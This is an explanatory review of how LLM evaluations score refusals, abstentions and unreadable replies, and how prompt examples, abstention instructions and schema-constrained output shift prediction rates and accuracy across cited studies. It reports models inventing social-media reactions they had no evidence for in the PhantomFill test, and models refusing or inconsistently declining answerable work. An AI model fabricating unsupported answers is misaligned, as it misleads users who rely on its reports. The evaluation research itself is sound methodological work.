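GPT-4o sometimes answered a slice that it had earlier refused, so a refusal did not reliably mean that it was unable or unwilling to judge the image. The program sent GPT-4o 71,542 requests, 30,018 of them for slices it never answered. The other 41,524 requests produced 25,705 answers, so at least 7,910 of those slices needed a second or third request. With a single request per slice, the prediction rate would have been at most 50% instead of 72%.

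GPT-4o was also somewhat more likely to answer when the slice showed a pathology. It answered about 75% of those slices and 71% of the rest, an odds ratio of 1.19. Sozer and colleagues suggest that a safety system meant to avoid missed diagnoses may be responsible, but they could not test this. The answered slices were not a random sample, so a comparison based on them alone can be biased.

When comparing the models' accuracy, Sozer and colleagues counted unanswered slices as errors. For GPT-4o's own results, they report accuracy with and without the unanswered slices, but leave those slices out of its sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy slices it judged correctly). Gemini was right about pathology on 74.5% of slices and Grok on 65.6%. GPT-4o's rank depends on whether unanswered slices count as errors. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

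| Treatment of unanswered slices | GPT-4o's accuracy | Place among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 53.5% | Third |
| Leave them out | 74.3% | Second |
| Read them as "no pathology" | 76.6% | First |

The last rule leads to first place in the table because about 80% of all slices showed no pathology. Calling every slice normal would have scored 80.4%, better than any of the models. Sozer and colleagues also tried this rule with the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model separates diseased from healthy slices regardless of how common each is. GPT-4o scored 56.1% and Gemini 58.5%, where 50% is chance.

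### A benchmark where the rule hardly mattered

Khalid and colleagues found that the coding rule mattered much less. They scored each model twice, leniently by leaving out unreadable replies and strictly by counting them against the model. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on abstracts that report a link and its accuracy on those that do not. With no examples in the prompt, strict scoring lowered balanced accuracy by at most one point and did not change the models' ranking, even though 17.1% of PMC-LLaMA's replies were unreadable.

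This result is partly due to how few replies were unreadable. With this prompt, 12 of the 19 models produced no unreadable replies, so the rule could not affect them, and for each of six others, at most 3.2% of replies were unreadable.

The evidence on models with many unreadable replies is weaker than it looks. The paper describes strict scoring in two ways, once as marking unreadable replies wrong and once as counting them as verdicts of "no link". About 70% of the abstracts reported no link, so the second method would turn many unreadable replies into correct answers, as it did with the brain scans. The published figures fit the second method better. When the prompt contained three examples, 10.76% of Qwen2.5-72B's replies were unreadable. Marking them wrong would have lowered its balanced accuracy by at least about six points, but the paper reports a drop of one point. PMC-LLaMA's score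 is also uncertain, since one table gives its lenient balanced accuracy as 0.50, the level of guessing, and another as 0.64.

### Dropping a non-answer or marking it wrong

Researchers disagree about what to do with replies they cannot grade. *JMed48k* marks refusals, unreadable replies and technical failures as wrong, so that every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its score by declining hard ones. It argues that a licensing exam measures correct answers, and a model that gives no usable answer has not produced one. The drawback is that a network fault lowers a model's score as much as a wrong answer does.

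*AusClinBench* leaves failed calls and unreadable replies out of the score and reports them separately. This keeps connection faults from lowering a model's score, but it can also raise the score of a model that gives unreadable replies to questions it would have got wrong. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) counts a reply that withholds a required value as rejecting the problem, and a call that ends without any reply as a failure.

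When the answers are probabilities, a test can also replace a non-answer with a default value. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) replaces a refusal, a cut-off reply or an empty one with the prior, the probability before the model saw any evidence, and flags the replacement. It resends a request after a network error but never after a refusal. Most question sets have no such neutral value.

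For those, Fu, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sino-US-DrugQA*, show a good way to report the results. They gave four models 11,444 multiple-choice questions about drug regulation in the United States and China, without examples, and asked for replies in a fixed format. Any question without a valid answer after up to five retries stayed in the denominator and counted as wrong. They list the share of valid replies and the number of failures next to each accuracy:

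| Model | Correct | Accuracy | Valid replies | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9,891 | 86.43% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9,828 | 85.88% | 99.07% | 106 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9,757 | 85.26% | 99.88% | 14 |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | 9,523 | 83.21% | 99.95% | 6 |

Readers can use these counts to apply a different rule. Leaving out Gemini's 106 failures gives 9,828 correct out of 11,338, or 86.68%, slightly above GPT's 86.43%. When two models score this closely, even a failure rate under 1% can change which ranks first. Fu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two, so neither ranking is good evidence that one model is more accurate.

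Their table could still be more detailed. It reports the share of valid replies after retries, so a model that needed five attempts looks as reliable as one that needed only one. It also combines all failures into a single total, so a refusal would look the same as a reply with a missing bracket.

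## Whether examples in the prompt make models answer more

A common explanation for differences in prediction rate is that zero-shot prompts let a model decline, while few-shot prompts make it answer. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. A zero-shot prompt leaves declining open, and models take that opening.
2. Demonstrations show only questions that received an answer.
3. Models copy the pattern of the demonstrations.
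4. Few-shot prompts therefore raise the prediction rate.

Examples in the prompt could make models answer more in two ways. They show what an answer should look like, which can turn an unreadable reply into a readable one. They also show every question getting an answer, which might discourage "I don't know". There is fairly good evidence that examples can make replies readable. Their effect on abstention varies between models, and some models abstain more when given examples.

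### Models often answer without any examples

A model that is free to decline may still answer. Given only the SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini left most of them unanswered, but o4-mini answered nearly all of them. *AbstentionBench* includes questions that lack necessary information, rest on a false assumption or have no agreed answer. Even leading models often gave definite answers to these questions instead of pointing out the problem.

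Explicit permission to decline often matters more than the absence of examples. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that just adding an "Unknown" option made some models abstain often. In a study of legal questions described below, when the prompt had neither examples nor permission to say "I don't know", none of the eight models abstained on more than 1.4% of questions.

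If a model already gives gradable answers to 98.6% of questions, no prompt can raise its prediction rate by more than 1.4 points. Examples can therefore increase the rate substantially only if the model leaves many questions unanswered under the zero-shot prompt, and their likely effect depends on why it leaves them unanswered.

### Examples can make replies readable

The side test by Desai and colleagues supports the claim that examples make models answer more when the problem is format. Phi-3.5 Mini judged whether online comments were toxic after seeing zero, two or four examples, with or without an instruction to reply only "True" or "False". Without the instruction, examples sharply cut the number of unusable replies and raised accuracy, but even four examples left more unusable replies than the instruction alone. With the instruction, adding examples barely changed either the number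 of unusable replies or accuracy.

The model copied the mix of labels in the demonstrations as well as their format. Half of the demonstrations were labeled "True" and half "False", whereas 89.2% of the comments in the dataset were "False". Without the instruction, the model's answers moved toward an even split as the number of demonstrations grew. A model that answered "True" half the time could be right on at most 60.8% of the comments, while one that always answered "False" would be right on 89.2%. With the instruction, the answers stayed much the same however many demonstrations the prompt contained. So models can copy the pattern of their examples, as the claim assumes, but how much they copy depends on the rest of the prompt. The test covered only one small model and one dataset.

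Desai and colleagues also compared their zero-shot scores with those from HELM, an older benchmark suite that uses few-shot prompts. The two projects shared 14 benchmarks and three models. Scores on the six multiple-choice benchmarks were mostly close. The other eight benchmarks had free-text answers scored by exact match, and on four of them the two projects ranked the three models differently. The team dropped these four benchmarks. On one of them, Dyck, Llama-2-70B produced no scorable reply to any question.

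The two projects also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison as evidence about demonstrations. HELM tested the base versions of the Llama-2 models and used a setting that removes most randomness from the replies, while Desai and colleagues tested the chat versions at a more random setting. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 17.6% in their run and 85.1% in HELM's. With only three models, a small difference in one score can also change the ranking. The replies are better evidence. When the team read them, it found that the models had failed to follow the required format, and that this was driving the scores on the four benchmarks.

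A model may also understand the format and still refuse. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Desai and colleagues told models to respond only with a letter, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. The team scored refusals as wrong, so the model's accuracy could not exceed 33.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They did not test whether examples in the prompt reduce policy refusals, but their result shows that an instruction that fixes unreadable replies can leave refusals in place.

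### Two StableLM models that stopped giving void answers

A test of simple logic more clearly isolates the gain that comes from readable answers. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 432 yes-or-no questions about geometric figures, such as whether every green figure must be a triangle if every triangle is green. The zero-shot prompt ended with "Answer with yes or no only." The few-shot prompt added six solved examples, three answered "yes" and three answered "no".

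About 30% of the zero-shot replies from two StableLM models began with neither word. Raganato and colleagues marked these replies void and counted them as wrong. When the prompt included the six examples, there were no void replies, and overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 53.3% for the smaller model and from 39.4% to 52.6% for the larger one.

These large gains do not show that the models became better at logic. If each model answered about 70% of the zero-shot questions, its selective accuracy was already around 55%, slightly higher than with the examples. Dividing the gain in overall accuracy by the 30-point rise in the prediction rate gives a net marginal accuracy of about 50% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one. Guessing would produce about the same accuracy on questions with two possible answers, and always answering "no" would have scored 50.9%.

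Besides adding examples, the few-shot prompt began with a statement that the model was an assistant that replies only with yes or no. The zero-shot prompt already contained a similar instruction, so the examples probably caused much of the difference in results.

None of the other 22 models had this problem with void answers, so examples could do little to raise their prediction rates. Accuracy fell in 16 of them, including GPT-4, which dropped from 72.3% to 62.5%. These are older models, but the same six examples that helped those failing to give an answer made most of the others less accurate.

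Examples don't always improve the format, either. In Khalid and colleagues' test on pathogens and diseases, Qwen2.5-72B gave more unreadable replies with three examples than with none.

### Legal questions with permission to decline

None of these results shows whether examples make a model less likely to abstain. Testing this requires giving the model a real option to abstain in the prompt and counting abstentions separately.

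El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, asked eight small open models 8,920 questions about court cases and legislation, such as who wrote the majority opinion in *Lau v. Nichols*. They tested zero-shot and few-shot prompts, both with and without the instruction "If you don't know the answer, respond with 'I don't know'". The few-shot prompts contained five examples about the same kind of fact, each with an answer.

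The table shows some of the results as percentages, with the zero-shot figure before each arrow and the few-shot figure after it. SaulLM is Mistral-7B trained further on legal text. Fuzzy matching, unlike exact matching, accepts any reply that contains the reference answer or a listed alternative name.

| Model | "I don't know" allowed | Abstained | Overall accuracy, fuzzy | Selective accuracy, fuzzy | Selective accuracy, exact |
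|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | Yes | 85.6 → 39.8 | 9.9 → 48.9 | 68.3 → 81.2 | 3.7 → 35.6 |
| SaulLM | No | 0.1 → 0.0 | 60.9 → 62.9 | 60.9 → 62.9 | 0.8 → 30.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 14.9 → 5.8 | 55.6 → 59.4 | 65.3 → 63.0 | 0.1 → 8.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 11.8 → 30.5 | 30.3 → 45.8 | 34.4 → 65.8 | 1.7 → 25.0 |
| Gemma-7B | No | 0.4 → 8.9 | 35.2 → 29.9 | 35.3 → 32.8 | 0.8 → 2.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 4.5 → 83.2 | 55.0 → 7.9 | 57.5 → 47.2 | 4.4 → 18.9 |
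| Llama-2-7B | No | 0.1 → 1.0 | 59.7 → 41.8 | 59.7 → 42.2 | 0.8 → 19.4 |

When models were allowed to decline, the examples lowered abstention in three of them (SaulLM, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) and raised it in the other five. The increases were often large, such as from 2.1% to 33.5% in Phi-3 and from 4.0% to 21.2% in Gemma-2B. When models were not given permission to decline, abstention was rare, but the examples still raised it in six of the eight. These increases should not have happened if models simply copied the habit of answering from the examples.

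The results for Mistral-7B fit the claim. With examples in the prompt, the share of questions it answered rose by 9.1 points, its overall accuracy rose by 3.8 points, and its selective accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

SaulLM also answered far more questions with examples, but its overall and selective accuracy both rose. Its prediction rate went from 14.4% to 60.2% and its overall accuracy from 9.9% to 48.9%, for a net marginal accuracy of about 85%. Selective accuracy rose because this was above its zero-shot value of 68.3%. Without permission to decline, SaulLM answered almost everything and was right about 61% of the time without examples and 63% with them. It had therefore been declining many questions that it could answer, which helps explain the jump in overall accuracy. If its answers were the same with and without permission, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it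 declined under the zero-shot prompt.

Llama-2 moved in the opposite direction. It abstained on 4.5% of the questions when given only permission to abstain, 1.0% when given only examples, and 83.2% when given both. El Hamdani and colleagues remarked on how often models abstained without having seen an example of abstention, but did not explain it. The examples may have taught the models to reply in a few words, and "I don't know" fits that style better than the long replies they would otherwise write. Testing this would require varying the length of the answers in the examples.

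Declining more questions also did little to improve Llama-2's accuracy on the ones it answered. With few-shot prompts, permission to decline cut the prediction rate from 99.0% to 16.8% but raised selective accuracy only from 42.2% to 47.2%. Declining at random would have left selective accuracy near 42%, so the model was only slightly better than chance at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

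An older study, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), found a similar split between models. It tested three models on questions about passages that did not always contain the answer, and used an F1 score to measure how well each model recognized unanswerable questions. The score is high when a model declines most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, adding two answered examples to the prompt raised Flan-UL2's score from 46.3 to 67.7 but lowered OPT-IML's from 43.9 to 10.0. F1 measures how accurately a model declines rather than how often, but a score of 10.0 means that OPT-IML rarely declined the questions it should have.

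### How exact matching mixes format with knowledge

In the legal study, the same examples could appear to help a lot or very little, depending on the scoring method. The clearest case is SaulLM when it wasn't given permission to decline, because it answered essentially every question with or without the examples. The five examples raised its exact-match accuracy from 0.8% to 30.0%, but its fuzzy-match accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.9%. Most of the apparent gain came from wording, because the examples taught the model to give just the name.

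For Llama-2 with permission to decline, selective accuracy rose from 4.4% to 18.9% under exact matching but fell from 57.5% to 47.2% under fuzzy matching.

Fuzzy matching has the opposite weakness, since a long reply is more likely to contain the reference answer by accident. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a reply that a case "applies to the state of Louisiana, United States", which is wrong but contains the correct answer, "United States". They looked for such cases and added rules to catch them. Any that remained would favor the zero-shot prompts, which tend to produce longer replies, so some of Llama-2's apparent loss may come from shorter replies matching by accident less often.

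The examples still improved some answers. When Gemma-7B had permission to decline, it declined more often with examples, yet its overall accuracy rose by 15.5 points. Declining a question cannot add a correct answer, so the model must have given better answers to questions it was already attempting. The team found that examples often showed models what kind of answer a question called for. Asked where a law or ruling applied, models without examples tended to name a state when the reference answer was the whole country. They also reversed the plaintiff and the defendant, even though a case name normally lists the plaintiff first. On questions that a model answered both with and without examples, the examples raised selective accuracy for six of the eight models when they had permission to decline and for five when they did not.

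Instructions can have side effects of this kind too. With few-shot prompts, Gemma-7B's overall accuracy was 45.8% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" and 29.9% when it did not. Declining to answer cannot itself add correct answers, so the extra sentence must also have changed what the model wrote when it did answer.

### Medical questions with an option to abstain

Multiple choice avoids most of these wording problems. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, added an abstention option at a random position among the answer choices for medical exam questions. In the few-shot version, each prompt included the four training questions most similar to the test question. These examples also listed the abstention option, but it was never the correct answer.

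In tests by Machcha and colleagues, examples greatly changed how often some models abstained, although the researchers concluded from median changes that the effect was negligible. On MedQA, when the 17 open models answered without first writing out their reasoning, examples lowered abstention in 13, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The median change was a drop of about two points, but abstention fell from 22.2% to 1.3% in Qwen3-14B and from 38.2% to 12.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. The four GPT models never chose the abstention option, with or without examples, so examples could not have made them abstain less.

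Overall accuracy rose for different reasons in the two Qwen models with these large drops. The table gives zero-shot and few-shot results in percent. Selective accuracy is calculated from the published abstention and accuracy figures.

| Result on MedQA | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction rate | 61.8 → 87.5 | 77.8 → 98.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 38.1 → 48.4 | 37.2 → 62.3 |
| Selective accuracy | 61.6 → 55.3 | 47.9 → 63.1 |
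| Accuracy with no abstention option | 54.3 → 52.1 | 47.8 → 63.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.3 points of overall accuracy because it answered more questions, but it lost 6.3 points of selective accuracy. Its net marginal accuracy was about 40%, above zero but below its earlier selective accuracy. When it had no option to abstain, its accuracy fell slightly with the examples (last row), which suggests that they did not help it answer the questions better.

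Qwen3-14B improved on every measure. Its net marginal accuracy was about 120%, which is possible only if the examples also increased the number of correct answers on questions it was already answering. Its accuracy rose by almost 16 points even without the abstention option. With the option, overall accuracy rose for both models, so a tester who looked only at that measure would miss that only one of them had become better at the questions.

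Answered examples reduced abstention more consistently in the medical study than in the legal one. One plausible reason is that the medical examples included abstention as an option but never as the chosen answer, whereas the legal examples didn't include "I don't know" as an option at all. The studies also used different models, questions and answer formats, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is correct.

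### Examples that decline

Testers usually choose prompt examples in which every question is answered. They can also include examples of declining to answer, which should make models decline more often if models imitate the examples.

Sinha and McDonald's test on radiology reports fits that expectation, since their models declined more often once the prompt included an example of an unanswerable question. This addition also lengthened the prompt from two examples to three, but the original two had shown only questions with answers, so the most likely cause is that the new example showed a refusal to answer.

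Machcha and colleagues ran a second version of their test in which "abstain" was the correct choice in about a quarter of the pool from which they drew demonstrations. This time, examples raised abstention in 11 of the 17 open models and lowered it in six. Three of the models changed direction clearly:

| Model | Abstention when no demonstration abstained | Abstention when about a quarter of the pool abstained |
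|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% → 6.1% | 13.2% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6% → 6.5% | 12.6% → 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1% → 8.9% | 21.4% → 30.1% |

The pattern suggests that demonstrations of abstaining encourage models to abstain, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the share of such demonstrations. The researchers also removed a key fact from every test question in the second version and from half of the pool of demonstrations. The zero-shot and few-shot prompts used the same altered questions, so missing information alone cannot explain the changes in the last column. But it could have changed how the models responded to the demonstrations. For instance, they may have learned from the demonstrations to notice a missing fact. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and the number of demonstrations fixed and change only how many of them show abstaining.

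Human annotators judged 49 of the altered questions and thought abstaining was right for 38. The Qwen models whose replies they checked abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. Fewer answers would have been better here, even though a prompt that produced them would have a lower prediction rate.

Showing a model an example of declining to answer may not help when the instructions already explain how to reply to an unanswerable question. Slobodkin and colleagues also tested prompts with such instructions. Adding two examples, one of them unanswerable, barely changed Flan-UL2's score for recognizing unanswerable SQuAD questions, which went from 92.3 to 92.5. OPT-IML's score fell from 85.4 to 79.3.

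The choice of a single example can also change how often a model abstains. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) compared four prompts that each contained one example. In one setting, the abstention rate ranged from about 8% to 73% depending on the prompt, while in another it stayed between 8% and 12%. Selective accuracy, the share of answered questions that were correct, was 51.5% under the prompt with 73% abstention and 62.9% under a prompt with 8% abstention, so more abstention did not make the remaining answers more reliable. A tester who tries only one set of examples may be measuring an effect of those examples that another set could reverse.

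### When the claim holds

Few-shot prompts are most likely to raise the prediction rate when a model would otherwise give answers that the scoring program can't read and nothing else in the prompt corrects this. Unreadable answers were common with base models and still occur with some instruction-tuned ones. A short format instruction can have the same effect as few-shot examples, as it did for Phi-3.5 Mini, without exposing the model to a particular set of examples' mix of answers.

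If a model already gives readable answers and isn't told it may abstain, its prediction rate is usually too high for examples to raise it much. Examples may still change its accuracy, by showing it what kind of answer is expected or by leading it to copy something unhelpful.

When the prompt allows abstention, it is hard to predict whether examples will make a model answer more, because the effect depends on the model and the examples. Examples with answered questions made most of the open models in the medical test abstain less, but made most of those in the legal test abstain more. Examples that show abstention tend to make models more cautious, though not in every case. These experiments give no reason to expect examples to reduce policy refusals.

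A tester cannot infer a model's prediction rate from whether the prompt was zero-shot or few-shot. The tester has to measure it from the replies and count abstentions separately from unreadable answers, because a prompt can reduce one while increasing the other.

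## How instructions and answer formats permit or prevent abstention

The prediction rate depends on the examples in the prompt, what the instructions say about declining, and how the tester collects the answer. The table lists seven common arrangements, starting with those that allow the widest range of replies.

| Arrangement | What happens to the reply | Can the model decline? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt does not mention abstention | The model may write anything | Yes, on its own initiative |
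| The prompt permits "I don't know" | The model may write anything, and the prompt suggests a way to decline | Yes |
| The answer options include "unknown" | Declining becomes one of the choices | Yes, by choosing it |
| "Respond only with A, B, C or D" | The prompt asks for a letter, but the model can still write other text | Only by ignoring the instruction |
| "Always give your best guess" | The prompt asks for a guess in place of "I don't know" | Only by ignoring the instruction |
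| Software restricts the output to a fixed schema | The model can write only text that fits the schema | Only if the schema has a value for it |
| The tester compares option probabilities | The model writes nothing | Only if the tester lists such an option |

An instruction makes some replies more likely than others, but a model can still decline to answer despite it, whereas restricting the output makes some replies impossible.

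### Permission to decline and instructions to answer

Moon gave 500 factual questions to 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt didn't mention abstention, the models declined 4% of the questions on average. Adding "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" raised the average to 55%.

The same permission to abstain affects models very differently. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested it on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts. The share of questions answered fell from 99.9% to 70.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, and from 96.3% to 0.2% for Llama-3-8B. Llama then had the highest selective accuracy, getting 88% of the questions it answered right, because it answered almost none. Selective accuracy was 78% for GPT-5 mini and 67.5% for Gemini.

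An "unknown" option has similarly uneven effects, since some models choose it often while the GPT models in the medical study never did.

Asking for a short answer can reduce abstention even when the prompt also invites abstention. Moon's models declined 20% of the questions when told to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 75%. They declined only 9% when the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words". So a brief style does not generally favor "I don't know", although such an effect was one possible explanation for Llama-2's behavior in the legal study.

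A strict answer format doesn't guarantee an answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals on WMDP showed. Telling a model never to abstain works better, but can still leave some non-answers. In another part of Moon's study, OLMo 3 declined 28 of 3,000 questions under that instruction, and 432 more of its replies hit the length limit.

### Output restricted to a schema

A schema specifies which fields a reply must contain and what values each field may take. Testers can describe it in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema. Commercial providers, including OpenAI, offer constrained decoding in their APIs, according to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025). *ExtractBench* (2026) notes that a model given the schema only in the prompt can skip a difficult field or leave it empty. Under constrained decoding, it can do this only if the schema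 allows it.

Blocking tokens also changes the odds among the replies that remain. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

Suppose a model is asked to choose between a weather service and "None". It gives 70% probability to starting an explanation, 20% to "weather" and 10% to "None". If the software allows only the two answers, "weather" rises to 67% and "None" to 33%. The model would then probably choose the weather service, even though its explanation might have said that no service was suitable.

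*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how the answer format affects models' responses to questions that have no answer. Thirteen models received a social media post with thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in free text, in a form where every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a definite value. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

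| Model | Free text | Form with a way to decline | Form requiring an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest evidence that a format can suppress abstention comes from GPT-5.5, which nearly always declined when it had a way to do so. In this test, Usman put the form in the prompt but did not enforce it, so models could still refuse to fill it in. Haiku refused in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. A program expecting a completed form would record these honest replies as format failures.

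Usman then enforced the form on five small open models, keeping "insufficient evidence" and empty fields available. In 200 trials, the models never declined to state the overall sentiment, the main themes or a typical reaction. They declined 12 times, always when asked how controversial the post was. Offering a way to decline may therefore not be enough, but the form did not necessarily cause the inventions, because the same five models had invented reactions in 82% to 100% of their free-text replies.

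The type of field also matters, because a model can decline to answer in a required text field but not in one that accepts only a fixed list of values. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, it chose a sentiment from the required list but wrote "no quote available" in the text field for a customer quotation.

An instruction in the prompt may not make up for a restrictive form. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment when they had no reactions to base it on. With the required form, GPT-5.5 and three open models invented answers as often as they did without the instruction, while Phi-4 stopped inventing them completely. Opus seldom invented answers with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials with the instruction.

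Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, separated two effects of constrained decoding, which limits the answers a model can give and also cuts off any explanation. Three small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten software tools or reply "None", in English and Korean. Lee compared free text, free text stopped after one line, and a one-line reply restricted to the tool names and "None".

In Korean, stopping the smallest model's replies after one line lowered correct abstention by 20.0 points, and restricting the answers raised it by 19.5. Comparing only free text with restricted output would have shown a half-point difference and hidden both effects. Across all the models, the restriction turned 698 wrong replies into correct abstentions, 545 of which had previously contained no readable answer, so much of the gain came from making replies readable.

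In English, when Lee only stopped the same small model after one line, it correctly abstained on 59.0% of the requests that no tool fitted. Restricting the answers lowered this to 35.5%, even though "None" was still available. It also raised the model's accuracy on requests that needed a tool from 16.5% to 43.0%, so a tester who measured only tool choice would see a clear improvement.

This may be why studies of answerable questions find little harm from enforcing a schema. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcement changed the accuracy of extracted values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for three models. Accuracy on fields that have an answer doesn't measure whether a model would leave an unanswerable field blank.

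Comparing option probabilities can also hide a model's preference for some other reply. Moon measured how much probability the 12 models gave to the four answer letters in multiple-choice questions. The letters together received less than half of the probability in 3% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Option scoring still selects an answer in those cases, so its 100% prediction rate does not indicate whether the model would have answered.

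### A stated threshold and the words "I abstain"

An instruction can also tell a model when to abstain. Moon tested whether models follow such an instruction on 1,000 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The models tested were an early, an intermediate and the final version of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B.

Moon used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by a statement that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Other prompts gave different thresholds. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tested adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

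The table shows the percentage of questions declined, averaged over the 12 models, and the results for Phi-4, a larger model that Moon tested separately.

| Stated threshold | 12 models, rule only | 12 models, with "I abstain" line | Phi-4, rule only | Phi-4, with "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% | 6% | 18% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% | 17% | 38% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% | 16% | 40% |
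| 90% | 19% | 92% | 14% | 41% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. A stricter threshold should make a model decline more, but when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

Abstention could hardly rise from 93%, but Phi-4 had plenty of room to abstain more and still rose by only about three points, so this limit doesn't explain the whole result. Results also varied widely with the wording of the 75% rule. The 12 models declined 10% of the questions when told to answer only if more than 75% sure, 24% when the rule described points lost for errors, and 35% when it told them to reply "I don't know" if less than 75% sure.

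### Whether the models applied the threshold

The models sometimes declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one. With the rule alone, these contradictions affected 13.5% of questions on average and 30% to 40% for the three OLMo 3 versions. They fell to 2% when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, although Moon checked only three thresholds with that line and five with the rule alone.

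The models may have used the threshold and still contradicted themselves, because stating a higher threshold might make a model less confident and some decisions may be close to random. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions, the final version of OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 questions.

The consistency under the "I abstain" line also doesn't show that the models followed the rule. Declining almost everything would be reasonable if the models rated nearly all their answers as more likely wrong than right. Moon estimated each answer's chance of being correct from the model's own true-or-false judgment of it, adjusted using graded answers. The estimate was above 50% for 46% of the questions, and the models got 71% of those right when they had to answer, so by that standard they declined far too many.

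A further test removed the need for a model to estimate its own accuracy. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Let *g*(*c*, *t*) be the model's probability of choosing to give an answer with a stated *c*% chance of being correct when the threshold is *t*%. Moon's measure of responsiveness was

$$E = \underset{c \in \{60,70,80,85\}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(c,50)-g(c,90)\big] - \underset{c \in \{20,40,95\}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(c,50)-g(c,90)\big]$$

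If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a model should give it when the threshold is 50% and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. It should withhold an answer with a 20% chance at both thresholds and give one with a 95% chance at both. A model that follows this rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

This score may understate their ability to use the rule, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own judgment of the answer as to the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only an abstract choice, the average rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3 scored between 0.30 and 0.51. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, could apply a threshold to a given probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 even with their own answers shown. But when they answered questions under the "I abstain" line, raising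 the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

### How the grader affects the result

The 20% abstention rate under the rule alone depends partly on the grader. Moon's main grader was a language model that counted any reply without a definite answer as an abstention. A simple program looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. The program counted about 14% of replies as abstentions over all 1,000 questions at a threshold of 75%. It found almost no abstentions for OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because these models left questions unanswered without saying so. On a random sample of replies, the model grader agreed with Moon's checked labels 97% of the time, and the program agreed 84% of the time.

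With the "I abstain" line, the two methods disagreed on at most 1% of replies, so the rise to 91% doesn't depend on the choice of grader. That choice does affect finer comparisons. When their stated confidence was above the threshold, the models answered slightly more often according to the model grader, but slightly less often according to the program.

Moon's results cover short factual questions and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Two of the four model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, also share nearly the same training recipe. Kalai and colleagues used the same threshold wording with four leading commercial models, which did abstain more as the threshold rose.

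### Stated penalties and rewards in larger models

Other tests of commercial models give mixed results. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models multiple-choice questions and stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. According to Moon's summary, leading models refused more when wrong answers lost more points, but did not choose the replies that would have earned the most points. They chose better when they faced the decision whether to answer on its own, or when they answered first, then estimated their confidence, and then calculated the expected score.

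Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that a correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and an error lost points, with penalties of up to 100. At the highest penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct is above 99%, but the models still answered almost every question, even when the questions were very hard.

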